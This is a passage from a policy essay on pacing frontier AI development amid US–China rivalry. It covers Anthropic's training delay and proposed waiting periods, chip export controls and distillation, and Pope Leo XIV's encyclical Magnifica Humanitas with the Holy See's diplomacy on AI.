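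Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf argues that those supervisors are there because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. An AI evaluator would also work beside people who earn far more. By Karpf's account, Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth of that, the good ones will apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, an energy company that later collapsed in scandal.

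Amodei (2026) later answered part of this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. It calls for a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Government agencies or organisations they license would test models, and the government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Such a law would give the evaluators the authority that Karpf says they lack, though it would not by itself settle who pays them. Karpf's complaint about self-interest is harder to answer. A speed limit that applies equally to every company tends to preserve their current ranking, which benefits the leader. But a leading company that called for no limit would also be serving its own interests, so the rule has to be judged by its effects.

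### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. ABC News reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety.

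Anthropic planned to use the time to improve alignment and to make its models' weights (parameters) harder to steal. A rival that copied the weights would immediately erase the lead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

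The six-week delay, which Amodei called "substantial", equals 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to twelve months, but it sets progress back by less than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Three days is less than 2 percent of a six-month lead. The decision therefore barely reduces the United States' lead over China, and for the same reason the delay alone adds very little safety. Moving 100 people to safety work may do more for safety.

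Anthropic's other experiment could have a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. This would directly slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build the next. The public could use the new model during the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

| Policy | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
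|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and he stresses that those for the longer waiting period are very uncertain. They assume that a company keeps to the 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, and that the longer rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If the estimates are roughly right, the longer waiting period would use up much of a four-to-nine-month lead. It is the first of Anthropic's ideas that would test whether Washington is willing to give up some of its lead.

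Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. This is evidence against the idea that markets penalise any sign of caution, but it is weak evidence, because it covers one day's trading in a newly listed company and the delay was short enough to give shareholders little to fear.

Lifland thinks that even the 60-to-90-day rule falls far short. He expects that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, longer than any plausible American lead. He therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly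 because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The two disagree largely about how long safety work will take. A longer lead could provide most of the time needed if one or two years are enough, but only an agreement could provide ten.

### How chip controls could lengthen the lead

The export controls that began in October 2022 are the main American tool for keeping China behind. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send an advanced AI chip to China, and the bureau can refuse. The controls also cover chipmaking machines, so they restrict the chips China can make later as well as those it can buy now.

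Anthropic argues that a shortage of chips also slows the discovery of ways to use them more efficiently, because a laboratory with less compute can run fewer experiments. The effect should grow as AI systems take over research, since their work also uses compute.

Anthropic's May paper cited a forecast, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. These figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design, which add to the American total. Even if Huawei's output grew fivefold from its 2026 level, the increase Chinese chipmakers hope for, it would be only a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output.

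Anthropic believes that tighter controls and an end to illicit copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that a longer lead would help safety because, when two countries are almost level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to pass rules. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the stronger team likewise took every precaution only when its lead was large. Amodei later asked for an extra year or two, and a lead of 12 to 24 months would allow that much delay if the follower kept its pace.

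Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because the controls hold back companies that compete with it on price. Four years of controls have also not produced the lead it describes, and the gap is still probably only four to nine months. Anthropic blames loopholes, which makes its view hard to test, because it could cite a wide gap as proof that the controls work and a narrow one as proof that China is evading them. It has better evidence from executives at Chinese companies, some of whom name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint. One called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". These executives have no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of a policy that hurts them, although they would like Washington to drop it.

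### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

Some chips reach China illegally. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers that contained advanced American chips. Anthropic writes that, according to American officials and news reports, DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that are banned from sale to China.

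Until November, Chinese companies could also legally rent time on chips in other countries, because American law controlled the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way, in data centres in Southeast Asia.

The government moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a licence is now needed when such a data centre provides "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent company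 is in China. This could apply, for example, to a data centre in Malaysia that rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba. To make it harder to divert chips, the rule also requires licences for sending advanced ones to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

The new rule will be harder to enforce than a ban on shipments, because officials have to find out who is using a computer in another country. It may still matter a good deal. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. By early December it was too soon to see any effect on Chinese models.

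Distillation partly gets around the chip controls, because the copier benefits from training that somebody else paid for. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. A former ByteDance researcher said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid building their own supply of training data. But none of this shows how much of the laboratories' progress depends on distillation, and Anthropic also credits them with world-class talent.

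Anthropic's account weakens the argument that America cannot slow down. If Chinese models stay close mainly by copying American ones, slower American releases would slow Chinese progress too. Blocking the copying would also make it easier for America to slow down without losing its lead. In the worked example, a follower that got half its speed from copying would fall to half its old pace if it could no longer copy. The leader could then halve its own speed and keep its eight-month lead indefinitely.

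Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei makes a version of this argument. Amodei says that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten the controls on chips.

### Do the controls defeat their own purpose?

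One objection is that the controls push China to make its own chips. If Chinese companies could buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, they would have less reason to buy from Huawei, and Huawei would have less money to improve its products. Chan thinks the controls of 2022 and 2023 did make self-sufficiency a higher priority in Beijing. Anthropic replies that China had set up its main programmes for the chip industry, including Made in China 2025 and a large state investment fund, years before the controls.

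Both are partly right. Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2022, but the controls gave that industry customers, and Chinese chips have since taken a large share of the domestic AI market from Nvidia. Dropping the controls now might not make China dependent on American chips again, since Beijing has already chosen to limit imports of Nvidia's H200. But China's chip industry makes only a small fraction of the computing power that American companies can buy. So far the controls have deprived China of more compute than they have encouraged it to produce. That could change in the 2030s, and an American government that expects the critical period to come before then may accept the risk.

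Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reports a Chinese engineer's reply to an earlier article by Amodei. The engineer argues that export controls may change the pace of competition but cannot stop the world from moving towards more advanced AI. This is a good argument against trying to keep AI out of China for ever. Pacing requires much less, because if China is a year behind, the United States has up to a year in which it can slow down without being overtaken.

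Other critics think the controls make the rivalry more dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to a belief among American policymakers that whoever first reaches something like AGI will win everything. A government that acts on this belief tells its rival that coming second would be a disaster, which is how a security dilemma begins. Bauschard adds that a huge American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI. On this view, Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months might be less safe than a shorter one.

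The controls have clearly added to Chinese suspicion, and Amodei's support for them made it easier for the *Global Times* to present his pacing proposal as an attack on China. But the controls have not ended contact between the two governments. In a CNBC interview during the May summit in Beijing, Bessent credited the American lead for China's interest in discussing guardrails, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Bessent has an interest in saying so, and Beijing may have wanted the talks for other reasons. China has not attacked Taiwan or American data centres either, but the United States has never had a lead as long as the one Bauschard worries about, so that danger is untested.

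The objection most relevant to safety is that the leader may use a longer lead to go faster. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) recommended policies to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A country that always wants the largest possible lead will never give up any of it to slow down. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier to raise safety standards. He argues that the company is also racing to superintelligence and that its example encourages others to do the same.

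There is little evidence that American companies slow down when China is further behind. Chinese models have trailed by as much as fourteen months since 2023, and no American company is known to have used such a gap to hold back its research. Amodei would answer that a slowdown in those years had little purpose. That is reasonable, but it means the claim about safety rests on a promise. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April, OpenAI delayed Astra in September, and Anthropic delayed training in November, when the lead over China had been growing. But the work also sped up over the same period. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

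Competition among American companies makes the promise harder to keep. If chip controls added a year to the American lead over China, Anthropic would still be only a few months ahead of OpenAI. The companies would use the extra year for safety only if they could agree to slow down together, which raises the legal problems Amodei mentions, or if Congress required it. In November Washington tightened the controls without limiting the pace of American development, so the companies can use any extra time as they like.

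## What does the Holy See say about the AI race?

The Holy See rejects judging an AI slowdown by its effect on who is ahead, which is how governments and companies in the United States and China mostly judge it. Pope Leo XIV, an American elected in 2025, argues that being ahead in AI gives nobody a right to rule, and that a government remains responsible for its own conduct whatever its rival does.

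### The Holy See and its earlier teaching

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, led by the pope and recognised as sovereign in international law. It signs treaties and exchanges ambassadors with states. It builds no frontier models, so it can affect the race only by persuading people.

An encyclical is a formal papal letter that sets out Catholic teaching on a major question, and it is among the most authoritative texts popes normally issue. The Church expects Catholics to accept an encyclical's moral teaching, but it is not infallible in itself, and Catholics can disagree about how to apply its principles to a particular law. Encyclicals do not bind governments. Since John XXIII's *Pacem in Terris* in 1963, popes have often addressed them to everyone, which means giving reasons that people outside the Church could accept.

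The Vatican's work on AI began with design standards. In February 2020 its bioethics institute, the Pontifical Academy for Life, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, whose first signatories included Microsoft and IBM. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy, and a company could follow all of them while still racing to develop AI. In June 2024 Pope Francis told G7 leaders that AI is "above all else a tool", a phrase that Pope Leo XIV repeated in a message published by the Vatican (2025). Francis also asked the G7 to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In January 2025 the Vatican (2025) issued a longer note, *Antiqua et Nova*, which warned that such weapons could start a destabilising arms race and also discussed AGI and catastrophic risk.

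### What "disarming" AI means

Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026. According to Deseret News (2026), this was 135 years to the day after Leo XIII signed *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on capital and labour that became the foundation of Catholic social teaching. Leo XIV presented the encyclical on 25 May at an event where a co-founder of Anthropic also spoke (Fortune, 2026).

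*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) begins with two building projects from the Bible. In paragraph 7, the people of Babel build a tower because they fear being scattered and want stability and power, but they end up scattered anyway. In paragraph 8, Nehemiah rebuilds the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family its own section. The Babel story resembles a security dilemma because the builders bring about what they feared by trying to prevent it, although they have no rival.

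In paragraph 5, Leo writes that states used to guide innovation, but the main drivers are now private companies, often with more resources than many governments. His criticism of the race therefore covers companies competing for customers as well as states competing for power. This fits the evidence that American companies would hurry even without a Chinese competitor.

In the third chapter, Leo writes that AI "needs to be disarmed". He means that it must be kept out of weapons and also freed from people's desire for "geopolitical or commercial dominance" and their assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". A model that reads hospital scans, for example, would need disarming in this sense if its owner used it to dictate terms to a country's health service. The White House's Action Plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance", which is close to what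 Leo opposes.

Disarming AI "does not mean rejecting technology", Leo XIV adds. In the *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), given at the presentation, he said he chose a strong word deliberately, to attract attention and awaken consciences. He compared AI to nuclear technology. The Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament, but it also wants nuclear energy to serve everyone. The comparison works better as a moral point than as a policy. Inspectors can tell a power station from a warhead, but the same AI model can find security flaws for a defender or an attacker, so it would be much harder for governments to scrap only the dangerous models.

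The encyclical also defends accepting "a slower pace in adopting AI" at times. Leo writes that this does not mean opposing progress and calls it "an exercise of responsible care for the human family". His main reason is that the technology is growing faster than the norms, safeguards and institutions that should govern it. He adds that developers only partly understand their own systems, because they create a framework within which a model "grows" and do not design every detail. To make slowing down possible, he calls in paragraph 106 for "a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility", together with strong laws, independent oversight and informed users.

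That sentence about a slower pace concerns adopting AI, whereas Amodei's pacing proposal concerns developing it. A hospital that waits a year before using a model doesn't slow frontier development, since a laboratory can train a far stronger model without anyone adopting it. If Beijing's main goal is to spread AI through the economy, slower adoption would also hurt China more than the United States. Leo's attack on the contest for dominance does apply to development, but he doesn't say how fast would be too fast.

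In paragraph 107 Leo argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough. People must also be able to debate openly which values a system follows, and to judge those values by shared standards of social justice. Winning the race with a perfectly obedient AI would still trouble him if a few executives or officials had chosen its values.

### War and two kinds of realism

The fifth chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas* contrasts a "culture of power" with a "civilization of love", a phrase from Pope Paul VI that Leo uses in paragraph 186. He includes in the culture of power the normalisation of war, force without limits, AI in weapons, the crisis of multilateralism and "a supposed political realism".

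Realism is the view that states must look after their own power and security because no higher authority will protect them. Much of the case for racing rests on this view. By calling this realism "supposed", Leo denies that it describes the world accurately. In his first chapter he recalls a warning from Pius XII, pope during the Second World War, that an order run for "the advantage of the strongest" exposes weaker peoples to oppression and destroys trust between nations. The point about trust matters most here because, if the race is a trust dilemma, leaders who treat distrust as inevitable help to create it.

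Leo's alternative to this is a "healthy realism", together with dialogue, diplomacy and attention to the victims of war. In the encyclical he accepts that conflicts of interest will remain and that people will often disagree. He also concedes that appealing to the common good of humanity in the middle of today's wars "sounds like madness".

Leo is strictest about weapons. In May he spoke of "very troubling" reports of weapons so autonomous that people can hardly govern them. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that in October he told a meeting of scientists that "certain decisions must never be delegated" to machines. If officials put someone on a target list, he said, they risk reducing that person to "a mere data point". Rivalry creates strong pressure to break such a rule, because waiting for human approval slows an army down.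 Leo's "never" allows no exception, even against an enemy that has already automated those decisions. But he described the requirement as "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", which might allow a ship's crew to supervise a missile-defence system without approving each shot.

### Why a rival's conduct is no excuse

The argument against racing is spread across the encyclical, but it can be put in four premises and a conclusion:

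1. Every person has equal dignity, which does not depend on ability, wealth or "the right or wrong choices made". A government must therefore consider people in a rival country too, even if that country behaves badly.
2. Technical power gives no right to govern, so getting ahead is not a justification in itself.
3. People decide what AI becomes. Leo cites paragraphs 97 and 104 for their responsibility to guide it, change it and sometimes reject a use of it.
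4. AI is advancing faster than the safeguards around it, and the harm from haste falls partly on people who had no say.
5. A government that hurries is therefore responsible for the danger it adds, whether or not its rival is hurrying as well.

This conclusion is stronger for some acts than for others. Catholic moral teaching holds that nobody may do evil so that good may come of it, so an act that is wrong in itself, such as subjugating a nation, remains wrong even if an enemy does it first. Training a model quickly isn't wrong in itself, so whether to do it is a matter of prudence, and a prudent government has to take its rival's behaviour into account. But if Leo is right, it can't treat that behaviour as settling the question.

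The first premise changes the result of the earlier worked example, in which the race was a prisoner's dilemma with the loss from a disaster, D, set at 20. If a government counts the rival's people equally with its own and adds the two payoffs together, the total is 10 when both sides hold back, 5.2 when one races and 2 when both do. The government should then hold back even against a racing rival, because joining in lowers the total from 5.2 to 2. The two sides' positions are worth 10 between them in every case, so racing only moves the prize from one country to the other and adds risk. Catholic teaching does not work by adding up payoffs, and it forbids sacrificing a few people for a larger total. But the calculation shows that the race depends on each government valuing its own side's gain above the other side's loss.

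It also depends on the assumption that it makes no difference to the world which country leads, and many defenders of faster AI development would reject that.

### What if the rival has fewer scruples?

Marc Andreessen and Dario Amodei disagree about regulation, but both believe that Chinese dominance through AI would be a disaster for people well beyond the United States. If they are right, an American government could love its neighbours as the pope asks and still conclude that it must not fall behind, because restraint would leave the weak under a stronger and harsher power.

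The example can include the harm to the world if the rival ends up dominant. Call this harm x, and suppose that keeping level with the rival prevents it. Holding back while the rival races now gives a total of 5.2 − x, and racing still gives 2. Racing is therefore better if x is more than 3.2, about a third of what leading is worth. If D is 50, x has to be more than 8. Someone who fears both AI and the rival can honestly favour either racing or holding back.

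Leo's encyclical gives some support to Amodei's position. It is not neutral between political systems, since Leo credits Pius XII with recognising democracy as a way to ensure that authority is properly exercised.

Pope Leo XIV asks for multilateral institutions and diplomacy, and in his comparison with nuclear disarmament he never asks one country to disarm alone. Catholic teaching on nuclear weapons has long focused on joint reductions. In *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII wanted states to reduce their arsenals at the same time, with effective mutual controls. In the Bible, Nehemiah also had his builders keep weapons at hand while they worked on Jerusalem's wall.

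A second reply questions each side's claim to be the scrupulous one. Paragraph 5 of the encyclical repeats Francis's warning that knowledge and money give the few who have them an "impressive dominance" over everyone else. The warning makes no exception for people who mean well. Amodei and the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu each believe that their own side is the safer one, which is the belief behind Tan's "saviour premium", and at most one of them can be right. Leo challenges this belief when he denies that technical power confers a right to govern, whereas a warning about danger would leave it intact.

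A country could also do much of what the pope asks and lose little or none of its lead. The United States could keep people legally responsible for automated decisions about credit or employment, or publish the values its models follow, even if China did neither.

These replies weaken the objection but do not remove it. A government may face a rival that refuses every agreement, and have good evidence that the rival would use its power cruelly. *Magnifica Humanitas* states what such a government must never do and says that it remains responsible for its other choices. It does not explain how to work out how much speed the danger would justify.

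### What does going slowly cost?

Delay can kill people too. If AI helped to find a drug that saved 100,000 lives a year, and the drug arrived six months later, 50,000 more people would die. None of them would know that slower development had harmed them, so their deaths would be easy to overlook. Many would live in poor countries, where the Church's concern is supposed to be greatest.

Leo acknowledges in the encyclical that AI brings "tangible benefits across many fields", and in May he praised engineers working on technologies that could relieve "immense suffering". The *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026), delivered to a network of Catholic legislators on 21 August, says their task is "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely".

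Leo's answer to the objection is that a country can gain a great deal from AI and still fail its people. The goal in Catholic teaching is integral human development, which includes political freedom, family life and spiritual needs as well as wealth, and having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. Leo also asks who benefits. He told the legislators that fast development could leave poor countries dependent on rich ones and turn innovation into a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism", a danger he had raised in paragraphs 178 and 179 of the encyclical. Winning the race quickly would not reduce that danger and might increase it.

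That is a good argument about distribution, but it doesn't address how much people would lose through delay. The loss depends on what is slowed. A government could limit the training of the most capable models while hospitals went on adopting existing ones, so patients would lose relatively little at first. Leo's sentence about a slower pace is about adoption, though, and most of the benefits reach people that way. He worries there about systems incapable of mercy making decisions on jobs, credit and public services. Slowing those uses seems easier to defend than slowing medical research, and the encyclical would be more persuasive if it made that distinction.

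The Church holds that the earth's goods are meant for everyone, and Leo extends this principle to patents, algorithms, data and digital infrastructure. The principle is hard to reconcile with American and Chinese export controls. Taken alone, it would favour releasing models openly, but wide sharing conflicts with control because nobody can recall published weights. The comparison with nuclear energy suggests that Leo wants access for everyone under common supervision.

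### From principles to institutions

The most practical complaint about *Magnifica Humanitas* is that it proposes no mechanism for restraint, such as a limit on training, inspectors or a penalty for a state that cheats. Leo accepted part of this criticism in advance when he said in May, "We do not possess technical answers". Similarly, *Rerum Novarum* defended workers' rights but left legislators to write the laws.

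Moral teaching without enforcement can still affect some kinds of race. It would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma between governments that care only about themselves. In a trust dilemma, it could help by convincing each government that the other's leaders and public also want restraint. It could also persuade leaders to count harm to foreigners, which would make them judge a catastrophe to be worse. But the encyclical, unlike *Antiqua et Nova*, never explicitly mentions AGI or catastrophic risk, which would be the most obvious way to do that. It concentrates on harms that today's systems already cause.

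Leo kept returning to the subject after May. In early July, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, signed a message to the AI for Good summit on the pope's behalf, according to *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (Vatican News, 2026). The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* reports that the Holy See stressed international cooperation that month. In August, Leo told the Catholic legislators that oversight could work at local, national and international levels. A week later, he warned an institute of public administration that people were entrusting decisions about human life to machines, according to *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* (Hale, 2026).

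*What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026) notes that the pope had been discussing the idea long before the American argument about slowing down began in September. His position is milder than a call for a general pause, since the encyclical defends a slower pace only "at times". On 28 September he told reporters on the flight home from France that he was not "in panic mode" but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*). He also said that concerns about AI "should be taken seriously" (Channel NewsAsia, 2026, *Pope says concerns about AI 'should be taken seriously'*). The next day, the White House announced an accord that relied on companies to police themselves.

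At a Vatican meeting with AI researchers on 30 October, Leo came closest to answering the complaint about mechanisms. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark took part. Leo told them that the future of AI is not fixed. According to *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), he said that people who see its development "merely as a race to be won" risk looking only at the finish line and forgetting those left behind. He also said that machines are tools and should not have legal personhood, because people who suffer harm would then have to deal with "a faceless entity".

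Finally, the Pope said that the world already knows many of the ethical principles it needs but lacks bodies, above all international ones, that can put them into practice. He called this the "most urgent" challenge, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). Such bodies would need shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm.

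This moves the argument from governments' aims to the institutions they would have to build, a demand Mike Johnson had already rejected for the United States. It leaves much of the design open. Remedies suit harms such as a wrongly refused loan, where a court can compensate the victim afterwards. They are little use against an irreversible disaster, which an institution would have to prevent by inspecting models and stopping dangerous work. Leo's "independent oversight" could include that power, but he did not say whether it should, or what would happen if the United States or China refused inspections.

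## Where does the Holy See stand between Washington and Beijing, and what influence does it have?

The Holy See cannot force the United States or China to accept inspections or any other measure. It has no army, no AI industry and nothing to gain commercially if either country leads. But it has formal relations with most of the world's governments, observer status at the United Nations and a Church of 1.4 billion people. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University who has advised the Vatican on AI, told the National Catholic Register that the Church might be the only institution able to lead a moral discussion of the subject (*Can Pope Leo Help Stop the 'AI Arms Race'?*, 2026).

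The Holy See still has interests of its own. *Pope Leo XIV's First AI Encyclical* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, suggests that AI offers the Holy See a way to renew its influence as young people in Europe and North America drift away from religion. The Holy See must also consider Catholics in China, who may suffer if it angers Beijing. These interests may affect what it says in public, but they give it no reason to want either country to win.

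### Neutrality or opposition?

On the flight home from France on 28 September, a reporter asked Leo XIV what the United States and China should do to make their AI safe. He replied, without naming either country, that it would be irresponsible to "close our eyes" to the risks, according to The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026). *Magnifica Humanitas* does not blame either government by name.

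Leo takes no side on whether the United States or China should lead in AI, but he rejects both governments' belief that leadership is worth hurrying for. A mediator can hold that view and still treat both parties fairly, though neither government is likely to welcome his advice.

China is also further than the United States from meeting the encyclical's standards. Decode39's *Is China the elephant in the room of Pope's AI doctrine?* argues that those standards, which include independent oversight and a right to contest automated decisions, are hardest to reconcile with China's system. Americans can at least go to court or vote against the officials responsible.

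But Leo has more influence in the United States, which has less far to go, than in China. American Catholics, unlike Chinese Catholics, can hear him freely and vote accordingly. If he persuaded only Americans, the United States would hold back alone, which it could safely do only while its lead lasted. The international bodies he asks for would avoid this problem if China joined them.

### Relations with Washington

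The United States and the Holy See have had full diplomatic relations since 1984. Pope Leo XIV was born in Chicago, and Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio are both Catholics. Despite these ties, Donald Trump publicly attacked Leo in April 2026 for opposing the American and Israeli war in Iran. Leo told reporters that he did not fear the administration and was not a politician, according to National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Ten days later, he held a press conference at which he urged Washington and Tehran to return to talks. He also accepted that countries may control their borders but set limits on how they may treat migrants, according to Winfield's *Pope Leo says he carries a photo of a slain Muslim boy* (2026).

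Rubio visited Rome in May, after weeks of friction over Iran, Lebanon and migration. When Leo presented the encyclical later that month, Decode39's *Pope Leo XIV ties AI, peace and global order in new encyclical* described Washington and the Holy See as trying to manage widening differences, which by then included AI.

Vance responded favourably to the encyclical, saying that what he had read "sounds very profound" (Scanlon, *Vance says Pope Leo's new encyclical 'sounds very profound'*, 2026). In 2025 he had said that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI but that the Church was (Washington Examiner, *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think*, 2026).

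His praise committed him to very little. He had read only "bits and pieces", and he welcomed the document for updating the Church's teaching on just war, which sets out when a war can be morally justified. In April he had invoked that teaching in connection with the war in Iran. Leo calls the theory "outdated", partly because dialogue and diplomacy are better ways to resolve conflicts. That reasoning does not help a government defend a war. Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, adds that Leo keeps a narrow exception for self-defence and rejects "preventive" attacks.

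David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made a more serious argument. He too praised the emphasis on human dignity, but he asked how people would stop a government with sweeping power over AI from using it to "censor, surveil, and control citizens", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). An agency that can block a dangerous model could also block one that embarrasses officials. Leo also fears surveillance and wants independent oversight, but he has not explained how to keep an overseer independent of the government that appoints it. Sacks's argument is a stronger case against regulation than for speed, because a government that races to dominate AI will also acquire better tools for watching its citizens.

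Others in the technology industry were less polite, and some told the pope to stay in his lane. Love, who advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, answers that the pope has a degree in mathematics and leads a Church with more than 1,400 universities. Love also says that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, gave lectures near the Vatican in which he identified people who propose AI regulation with the Antichrist.

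Leo's disagreement with Trump himself became public in September. Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax", and Leo said they were not "fake news", according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). Leo also pointed out that the head of Nvidia was promoting guardrails for AI while opposing any government regulation. These remarks were unusually direct for Leo, who avoids naming countries.

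### Relations with Beijing

China and the Holy See have had no diplomatic relations since 1951, and the Holy See is one of about a dozen states that recognise Taiwan's government instead. The main link between Beijing and the Holy See is a provisional agreement of September 2018 on appointing Catholic bishops in China. Its text is secret, but as far as outsiders know, the Chinese side proposes a candidate and the pope accepts or refuses.

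The Vatican and Beijing still appoint bishops under their agreement. Leo approved a candidate for Chifeng, in Inner Mongolia, in June 2026, according to The Catholic Herald's *Leo approves new Chinese bishop in line with China-Vatican deal*. His ordination in July filled a post vacant for 20 years (Shi, 2026, *Vatican, Beijing agree on new China bishop as ordination fills 20-year vacancy*). In 2023, however, the Chinese authorities installed a bishop in Shanghai without the pope's prior approval, and Francis accepted the appointment three months later.

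Critics say the Holy See gets too little from its agreement with Beijing on appointing bishops. The Chinese government requires religions to adapt to Chinese culture and Communist Party leadership, a policy called sinicization. In November the charity Aid to the Church in Need pointed to growing persecution of Chinese Christians, according to Angelus News' *Centennial of Chinese bishops highlights tension over sinicization, Rome ties* (2026). Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, defended the agreement that week. "Of course, all agreements are imperfect," he said, as quoted in Limbu's *Cardinal Parolin confirms Pope Leo's approval of China bishop appointments* (2026).

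Beijing does not appear to have responded officially to the encyclical. The closest it has come is a remark by Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, eleven days after Leo presented the document. Asked about the AI race, she said AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026). Her remark is close to Leo's view, but the question did not mention him, and China has its own reasons to dislike a race in which it is behind.

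Green thinks the United States is at least willing to listen to the pope, whereas China is "absolutely not willing". That overstates China's refusal, since Beijing has kept the agreement on bishops going for eight years, and the bishops of Beijing and Haimen took part in the November conference in Rome at which Parolin spoke. Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit who works in the Vatican's culture and education office, argues that religious diplomacy keeps open channels that politics has closed, according to Kathpress' *Jesuit Spadaro zieht positive Bilanz zum China-Abkommen des Vatikans*.

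The encyclical also has Chinese readers. *Pope Leo XIV, artificial intelligence, and China's moral governance challenge* (Mong, 2026), published in a Hong Kong Catholic newspaper, connects it with *ren*, the Confucian principle of humaneness. The Fudan researchers discuss the encyclical at length and favourably. They agree with Leo that AI power is too concentrated in a few countries and companies, and they want governance that resists rival blocs and balances development with security. These views are close to Beijing's own, and the researchers apply none of Leo's criticisms to China, so a Chinese official could accept their version of the encyclical without changing anything at home.

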